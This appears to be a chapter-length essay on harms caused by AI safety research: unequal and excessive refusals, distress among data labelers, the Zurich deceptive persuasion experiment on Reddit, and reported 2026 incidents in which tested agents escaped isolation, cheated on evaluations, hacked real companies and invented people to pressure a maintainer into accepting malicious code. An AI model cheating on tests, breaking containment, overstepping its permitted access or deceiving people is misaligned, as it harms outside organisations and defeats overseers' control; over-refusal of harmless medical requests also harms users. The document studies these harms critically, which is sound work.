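The gap between groups can widen without making anyone worse off. Before its extra training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11% of the time in both African-American English and standard English. Afterwards, the rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9% respectively. A filter that catches 99% of hate in English and 60% in Hindi also gives Hindi speakers more protection than no filter. The unequal benefit may be unfair, but the added harm comes from what the filter wrongly blocks. The filter could also cause harm through false assurance if it replaces Hindi-speaking moderators.

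Most recent studies of refusal can't show which method is responsible for unequal refusals. Hasan and Biswas compare different finished models, and Haq and Saldías vary the user. Both studies find that current assistants refuse unequally, but neither tests the same model before and after safety training.

A paper that introduces a safeguard could supply the missing comparison by testing the same model with and without it, and reporting both errors for each group. With invented numbers:

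| Group | Harmless requests refused, without → with | Harmful requests answered, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 1% → 2% | 40% → 5% |
| Dialect | 2% → 6% | 40% → 12% |

The safeguard widened the gap in wrong refusals from 1 point to 4. If an author reported only the finished model's 4-point gap, readers couldn't tell how much of it existed before the safeguard.

The groups also have to be large enough. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same true error rate of 10% in ten languages, and researchers test 100 cases in each, chance alone will produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst language. Researchers would need about 200 cases per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one with a rate 5 points higher. Each type of error needs that many cases, because testing harmless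 prompts doesn't measure how much harmful text gets through.

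## Harm done while the research is carried out

Research can harm people while the work is still going on, before a safeguard is in use and making errors. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, call these research process harms and distinguish them from downstream consequences, which come from later use of the results.

A team might pay students to write death threats so that it can train a filter to recognise them. If a student has nightmares from writing the threats, the research process caused that harm, unlike the harm done later if the finished filter blocks someone's murder mystery, which comes from the result of the research.

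The research process can also harm bystanders. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of testing driverless cars on public roads, which puts everyone nearby at risk. They also warn that malware research could endanger other people's computers if the malware were released by accident, which is close to what happened in 2026.

Added harm, as defined at the start, includes both harm done during the research and harm that readers do with the published work, because neither would occur without the research. Harm done during the research is often easier to establish, because it doesn't require predicting what readers will do with a paper.

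### Why impact statements miss it

Impact statements usually focus on what a finished method might do in the world, and Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms does too.

The NeurIPS code has a heading for "Potential Harms Caused by the Research Process", which covers fair pay, approval for studies with human participants, and the privacy, consent and copyright of people whose data researchers use. The code doesn't mention people outside the research whom an experiment harms by accident. The closest item, on security, is under a separate heading about societal impact and concerns applications "when deployed in real world environments". An author could therefore comply with everything under the research process heading without considering what would happen if a test went wrong.

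Companies and government institutes also do much of their testing without submitting a paper to a conference, so nobody asks them for a statement.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers often use a "capture the flag" exercise to test how well it could carry out a cyberattack. The model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off some safeguards to measure the most the model can do. In several of these exercises in 2026, models attacked real targets.

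The largest case came to light in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's research network and of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

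The test itself made this more likely. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but thought the scoring program would check how they had found it. The program didn't check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

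OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

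The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

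AISI found no resulting real-world harm. This seems to leave out the lost time and worry of the people the agent tried to deceive, which is a small harm.

#### One contractor, several companies

Anthropic's three incidents all involved tests by Irregular, a contractor that checks models' cybersecurity skills for several AI companies. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also broken into another organisation during an Irregular test. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

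Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, again during an Irregular test. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the public learned of this only in September, when Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with the contractor to change the tests.

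Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the contractor's part in the incidents mainly to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address, and a few models targeted the real company.

| Tester | When the trouble began | When testers noticed | Changes made or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | One team saw signs in late May; a security alert on 19 July led to the full investigation | Stronger isolation; monitoring of models' written reasoning; staff should pause work after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false |
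| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | Continuous monitoring of test transcripts; stricter checks on contractors |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Internet access only where testers can justify it; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |
| Irregular | April, in Anthropic's tests | July | Withdrawal of the faulty test; more human review of what models do; a team to challenge its assumptions about containment |

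These changes should prevent many similar incidents, but removing the risk entirely would make the tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and both AISI and Irregular argue that tests sometimes need it too. A test completely cut off from the internet is safer for outsiders but may underestimate what a model could do to them later.

### Harm to the people who take part

Somebody has to read or write harmful text before researchers can train a model to avoid it. Ashurst and colleagues point out that data labelers are often badly paid and may have to look at racist, pornographic or violent material. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to label passages about topics like child abuse and torture. The labels were for a filter that would make ChatGPT less toxic. One worker told the magazine that he had suffered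 recurring visions after reading a disturbing passage.

This harm is particularly relevant to safety research because companies need people to read the worst text mainly to build safeguards. A company that only wanted its chatbot to write better emails could pay people to read emails instead.

Interviews and reports of poor conditions show that some workers suffer, but not how many do or how badly. Ashurst and colleagues discuss exposure to distressing material without measuring its effects. To measure them, researchers could give a standard questionnaire on distress to everyone who has volunteered to label harmful text, choose at random who starts now and who spends the first month on ordinary text, and repeat the questionnaire at the end of that month. Suppose serious distress rises from 8% to 15% in the first group and from 8% to 9% in the second. The harmful text would then account for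 about 6 percentage points of the first group's rise, or 12 more people with serious distress in a group of 200. The researchers would also need to follow up with workers who quit, since the most upset may leave first.

People who try to provoke a model into harmful answers face some of the same risks. Models can do part of both jobs, as in training methods that replace many human ratings with written principles, but someone still has to check the models' judgements.

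#### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike annotators, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, did not know they were part of AI research. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some from accounts posing as people with relevant personal experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also used a model to guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored the argument to fit.

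The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI is in a realistic setting, which counts as testing a dangerous capability. They argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unworkable, because people respond differently if they know they may be talking to a machine. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

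A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

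The researchers' argument about consent is partly reasonable, because a persuasion study with forewarned volunteers probably gives less realistic results. But that doesn't mean this experiment was necessary. OpenAI had already tested its models on discussions from the same forum by having people rate the arguments, without posting any of them there. That method can't show whether a stranger would change their mind in a live conversation, but it doesn't trick anyone into confiding in a fictitious rape victim.

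The realistic setting weakens the claim that this research adds no harm, because the experiment deceived real people to find out how well AI could deceive or persuade them. Without publication, society got less of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

### Tests of capability and work on robustness

A robustness researcher might reply that the break-ins have nothing to do with robustness. The testers were measuring how well models attack computers, not trying to make any model behave more reliably.

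This is mostly right as a defence of robustness research alone. Training a filter on a fixed collection of spam won't lead to a break-in at Hugging Face. However, the defence doesn't cover harm to annotators, because research on refusals and filters relies on their labels. It may also stop being true of break-ins, because researchers who want an agent to resist malicious instructions need to test it on realistic tasks, and may be tempted to connect it to the internet for the same reasons as AISI.

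The reply is a much weaker defence of safety research in general, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic say they run such tests to decide which safeguards their models need. If researchers count the resulting safeguards as a benefit of safety work, they should also count the break-ins as a harm.

Safety research is less clearly to blame in OpenAI's case than in the others. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet during training runs in May, before the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work in teams. That training was meant to make models more capable, so it would be unfair to blame safety research for the whole incident. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI ran for safety purposes, without the protections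 on the models its customers use.

### Would deployed agents have done the same?

Another reply is that the agents did in the tests only what they would have done for customers. If so, deploying them would cause the same kind of harm, and the harm is not specific to the research.

The testers' own evidence is against this. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of exercise, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. All three have an interest in reassuring the public, but they know their systems best, and it would be odd if switching off safeguards made no difference.

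A low rate can still produce many incidents if people use the agents enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent attacks an outsider in 1 of every 20,000 test runs and 1 of every 2 million customer tasks. With 140,000 test runs and a billion customer tasks, there would be 7 incidents in testing and 500 in deployment. The 7 testing incidents are still additional harm, because the companies and people affected would not otherwise have been attacked.

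But the tests might lead the developer to fix the fault before release. If all the incidents are equally serious, the tests do more good than harm as long as the fix prevents at least 8 of the 500. The argument is strong, but it would be weaker if the developer would have found the same fault in a better-contained test, since the 7 incidents would then have had no benefit.

Whether the no-added-harm claim is true therefore depends on which of its three readings is meant. "No new kind of harm" can still be defended, since cyberattacks and deception were already on the list of harms, although a test in which an agent attacks strangers on its own initiative doesn't fit those categories neatly. "No greater amount of any harm" is false, because Hugging Face and the others suffered break-ins that would not have happened without the tests. "No greater harm on balance" may well be true, but showing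 it would require knowing how often tests go wrong and how much harm they prevent.

### From a list of incidents to a rate

A list of incidents can't show how often tests go wrong, and even the number of incidents is uncertain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Two of its entries, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), appear to describe the same event, so a count of entries would probably include it twice. One of the machine-written summaries reports altered systems, while the other reports no damage.

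Counts of these incidents can also easily be too low. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies whose models got out during Irregular's tests. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as part of its internal evaluations, so the Irregular case is probably separate. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't give a total. Anthropic has reported a fourth incident since July, according to ETV Bharat. Google's three cases might have stayed secret without a newspaper's reporting.

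Outside reviews can miss incidents if their scope is too narrow. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, although the first signs of trouble had appeared in May.

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Three of the testers provide at least part of this information. AISI traced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions to a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have involved Mythos 5.

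| Source | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 | Unauthorised access to a real organisation |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet, even if it failed |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 | Same |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 | Same |
| Irregular | Not given | Not given | Below 1 in 10,000 | Incidents in "advanced simulations" |

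AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but its tests aren't necessarily that much more dangerous, because AISI counted failed attempts, gave every agent internet access and studied a single exercise. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so one persistent agent can raise the count for a whole series of runs.

Testers could make their figures comparable by agreeing on what to report for every series of tests, including series in which nothing went wrong. They would give the number of runs, count attempted and successful break-ins separately, and state which safeguards were off and whether the agents could reach the internet. They would also give each event an identifier, so that an event reported by a company, its contractor and a public database is counted only once. Hours of activity would be useful too, because a thousand short runs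 may be much safer than a thousand long ones. Irregular says its incidents usually came late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps.

A report of no incidents needs to state the number of runs, just as any other report does. If a tester sees no incidents in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event as rare as those Anthropic found.

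## How to write and judge an impact statement for a safety paper

Most conference authors have to write about the possible harms of their work, though a company that tests a model without submitting a paper doesn't. People disagree about whether this requirement improves the research.

### Does asking authors about harm change what they do?

Jessica Hullman, who also worked on one of the studies of NeurIPS statements described earlier, criticizes the requirement in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. She argues that authors gain little from being frank about harm, that they are trained in technical problems, and that many probably add a few sentences at the last minute. She also thinks the requirement contradicts itself, because it assumes both that consequences are hard to see and need careful thought, and that people who have never considered them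 can describe them well.

Defenders can reply that authors know their own method better than any outside critic, and that few would think about harm unless required to. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for the second point. It is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen some from their own work. Yet none looked for them routinely, only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Even then, participants called the statements superficial, and one pointed out that they make researchers think about harm while writing up a study, not while designing it.

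A refusal method meant to prevent harm can still cause it, for example by making a model refuse a nurse's legitimate request. Yet one professor told the interviewers that it made little sense to worry about negative consequences because her research was "really geared towards mitigating the problem that's out there". Safety researchers are especially likely to find this argument convincing, because the purpose of their work is to prevent harm.

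#### Asking before the work begins

Some funders ask about the effects of research before they pay for it. But their criteria tend to mention only benefits, which gives applicants little reason to bring up harm (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers grants from a large AI institute at the university. Applicants write at least a page on the risks to society and what they will do about them. Academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science respond, and the institute doesn't release the money until the review is complete. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 of the teams for further answers and eventually supported all 41.

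Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Interviews with 16 researchers give a more detailed picture:

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Might have changed, but had already collected the data | 1 |

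One of the four reorganised the whole project around privacy. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel also raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers were reporting on themselves, nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

#### Asking after the work is finished

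Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, checked what authors did instead of asking them. They studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, because it publishes all submissions and reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers for ethical concerns. Among these, the team found 446 that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared publicly in a new version. They compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

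In 217 cases (49%), the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they mainly changed the wording. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the rejection.

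The 17% could understate influence, because the study leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It could also overstate influence, since some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

Stanford's 58% includes any influence a researcher felt, so comparing it with ICLR's 17% doesn't show that early questions work far better. Four of the 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) could name a concrete change, which is much closer to 17%, and with so few interviews the remaining difference could easily be chance. Asking early still makes practical sense, because researchers can't redesign an experiment after it is finished.

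A commenter on Hullman's post suggested testing impact statements by having a conference excuse a random half of its authors from writing one, then checking a year later whether their work had turned out any worse for society. Effects on society would be almost impossible to detect paper by paper, but organisers could more easily count how many safety papers in each half measured over-refusal or changed what they released.

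#### Help from templates, catalogues and language models

Companies often put their researchers' work into products quickly, so reflecting on societal impact matters more in industry. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 industry researchers. They found obstacles to this reflection that included a culture of speed, misconceptions about what societal impact is, a lack of support, and the researchers' relationship with product teams. They then designed a template with these researchers and 16 specialists, and 15 interns tried it for a week. The trial tested whether the template was usable and useful, not whether it makes research less harmful.

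Hullman proposes that authors discuss harms by citing existing critical research, as they already do for technical work. The same commenter predicted that authors would copy the same few citations from one another, regardless of quality. A searchable catalogue might help. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built one from news articles about the undesirable consequences of technology. Nine researchers used it to add an average of seven consequences to those they had listed from memory and a web search. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences relevant to their own projects, in under 15 minutes on average. Both studies were small, and a longer list of consequences isn't necessarily better.

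Language models can also check what authors have written. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant based on GPT-4, offered to authors at NeurIPS 2024, that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers to it. Of the 78 who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% found it useful, although inaccuracy was the most common complaint. But when the researchers had a language model rewrite the authors' justifications, the assistant became significantly more lenient, and made-up justifications could raise a paper's score. Only one of the 15 checklist questions is about general effects on society, but the same problem surely affects that question too. A fluent statement now takes very little effort to produce, so fluency isn't evidence that anyone has thought about the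 harms.

### What researchers have proposed for safety papers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of dual-use risks, explaining whether the method makes irresponsible or malicious people more likely to misuse AI in dangerous ways. They also recommend that safety tests of finished systems consider misuse by users, by designers and by people who steal the model. Authors could consider the same three groups in their assessments. For example, a refusal method gives ordinary users little new power but gives designers quite a lot.

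This assessment would be short and fairly easy to write, but it would cover only misuse. A paper could pass it without mentioning that its method makes the model refuse four times as many harmless requests as before.

Ball and Hackemann's request is broader. They want alignment researchers to reflect more genuinely on the risks of their work and discuss them in their papers. They criticise ICML's ready-made sentences for making superficial answers easier. In their view, researchers can't credibly call for responsible AI unless they examine their own work sincerely. They don't propose a format, though, and because a reviewer can't check whether an author is sincere, it is more useful to ask for facts that a reviewer can check.

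Early applicants to Stanford's panel often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore added a second part to the question, asking what principles researchers in the field should follow to reduce each risk and how the applicants' own design applies them.

### A statement for the invented refusal paper

The refusal training in the invented paper from the start cut harmful answers from 10% to 2% but raised over-refusal from 1% to 4%. Suppose its authors wrote:

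> Our method makes language models safer by teaching them to refuse harmful requests. It raises no ethical concerns beyond those common to all language models.

Six questions show what is missing. All the further details about the paper are invented too.

The baseline for "beyond those common to all language models" could be the same model without the new training, or no released model at all. The authors work at a university and started from a model that anyone could already download, so the existing model is a fair baseline, and they only need to name it. If they worked for a company that was holding the model back until it refused more reliably, they would have to say so, because the fair baseline would then be no deployment.

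A Stanford case shows that a risk assessment can depend on an unstated baseline. Applicants developing remote-sensing tools for environmental research argued that their project added little risk because authoritarian governments could already build such tools for surveillance. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the panel replied that this argument relied on an assumption about what those governments would find attractive, and suggested collecting data on how people in each area were already being watched.

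**Who else could use the method, and for what?** The operator supplies a list of forbidden topics, so a censor could supply a different list. The authors test this in an afternoon by replacing their list with criticism of an invented government. The retrained model refuses 96 of 100 questions critical of that government. The method can therefore censor, but the authors haven't tested whether it censors better than an ordinary filter.

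**Whose harmless requests does it block?** The authors sort their harmless test questions by subject and find that refusals of medical questions rose from 2% to 11%. Patients and medical staff are therefore likely to bear most of the errors. All the questions were in English, so the results don't cover other languages.

**What do the authors release?** They plan to publish their code and the retrained model. They also have 40 phrasings that still get harmful answers from both their model and the original. Anyone could paste these into a chat window, so the authors leave them out of the paper and send them to the original model's developer.

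**What were the risks of doing the research?** The authors paid twelve students to write harmful requests, with approval from the university's ethics board, and two stopped because they found it distressing. Such approval covers only the risks of doing the research, although some of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed relied on their boards to catch harm to society as well. Under US rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research.

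**What did the authors measure?** They used 5,000 harmless questions, but only 300 were medical, so the 11% refusal rate on them has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show a real increase from 2%. They measured the refusals but not the harm those would do, and the statement should distinguish the two.

With these answers, the authors can write a statement of about 120 words:

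> After our training, the public model gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful test requests, down from 10%. Wrong refusals rose from 1% to 4% overall and from 2% to 11% on medical questions, so we advise against using the model in healthcare. We tested only English. Operators choose the forbidden topics and could use our method for censorship. In a trial, it suppressed criticism of an invented government, but we don't know whether it does so better than existing filters. We release the code and model, but not the 40 phrasings that still defeat it, which we reported to the developer. Two of the twelve students we paid to write harmful requests stopped because the work distressed them.

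The statement no longer includes the claim that the method "makes language models safer". The fall from 10% to 2% is more exact, and whether the model is safer overall depends on who uses it.

For the same reason, the authors don't claim that the benefits outweigh the harms. A company that wants to use the model can weigh the two using its own traffic, which the authors haven't seen. One Stanford interviewee complained that the review hadn't helped with weighing benefits against harms.

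The advice about healthcare is a practical step, so it answers the second part of Stanford's question, but fixing the problem would be better. If the authors had asked before training whose requests the method would block, they could have added a few hundred harmless medical questions to the training data. Now they would have to retrain the model and repeat every test, and they probably won't with a deadline on Friday.

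The statement doesn't mention that safer models might encourage wider deployment, because the authors have no evidence of this and one paper is unlikely to have much effect. If they know of a company that plans to release a product because of their method, they should add that.

### When one sentence is enough

A single sentence is enough if the six questions turn up little to report and the sentence gives a reason specific to the paper. For example, the statement for a proof about a spam filter might read, "We prove that changing up to two words cannot alter an existing filter's verdict; the main risk is that someone will present this as protection against larger changes." Readers learn from it what the paper does and how someone could misuse the result.

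A reviewer can test a short statement by imagining it at the end of an unrelated paper. The sentence about the spam filter would be out of place there, but "We foresee no negative impacts" would fit any paper, so it gives no information about the one under review.

The next check is to compare the statement with the paper's results. If the refusal paper claims no negative impact, that claim is false when an appendix shows that over-refusal rose, and unsupported when the experiments never measured over-refusal.

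*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* is a harder case because it gives reasons for answering "N/A" to the NeurIPS question about impacts. It describes itself as foundational work with no direct path to an application, whose impacts would come from whatever system used it. But under the conference's guidance, "NA" means that the work has no societal impact (the guidance is reproduced in *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper on how similar language models' answers are). Impacts that arise through another system are still impacts, so the reason doesn't support the answer.

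This looks more like a misunderstanding of the form than an evasion, especially since the same guidance says the conference expects many papers to be foundational. A reviewer could ask whether more varied output includes harmful answers that the model rarely gave before. Replying only that the work is foundational wouldn't answer that question. If the authors have checked and found no such answers, one sentence reporting that result would be a good statement.

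Long statements can be evasive too. An author can write 400 words about deepfakes and unemployment without mentioning the one group that the method serves worse.

### What a reviewer can and cannot require

A reviewer can reasonably ask authors to name their baseline, list the languages they didn't test, explain how they treated the people who took part, and correct any statement that their own results contradict. These changes take an hour or two. If a paper claims that a safeguard works but reports only the harmful requests it stops, a reviewer can also fairly ask for a test on a few hundred harmless prompts. Without that test, readers can't tell whether the model simply refuses everything.

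Reviewers can't reasonably demand proof that nobody will ever misuse a method. They also can't reasonably demand a list of every remote use, and the conferences don't expect one. Authors can't prove that their baseline is right, but they can say which one they assumed and why. Some problems can't be fixed by the time a reviewer sees them. For example, authors can't undo the distress of two students, but they can report it and treat the next group better.

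A single reviewer can't reject a paper, and loses any influence over it once the conference rejects it. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would then check whether those concerns remain, without telling the new reviewers about the earlier scores or venue.

Without such a rule, a reviewer should ask to see the revised text during the discussion instead of accepting a promise to add it later. Reviewers also shouldn't rely on each other to raise ethical concerns. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern.
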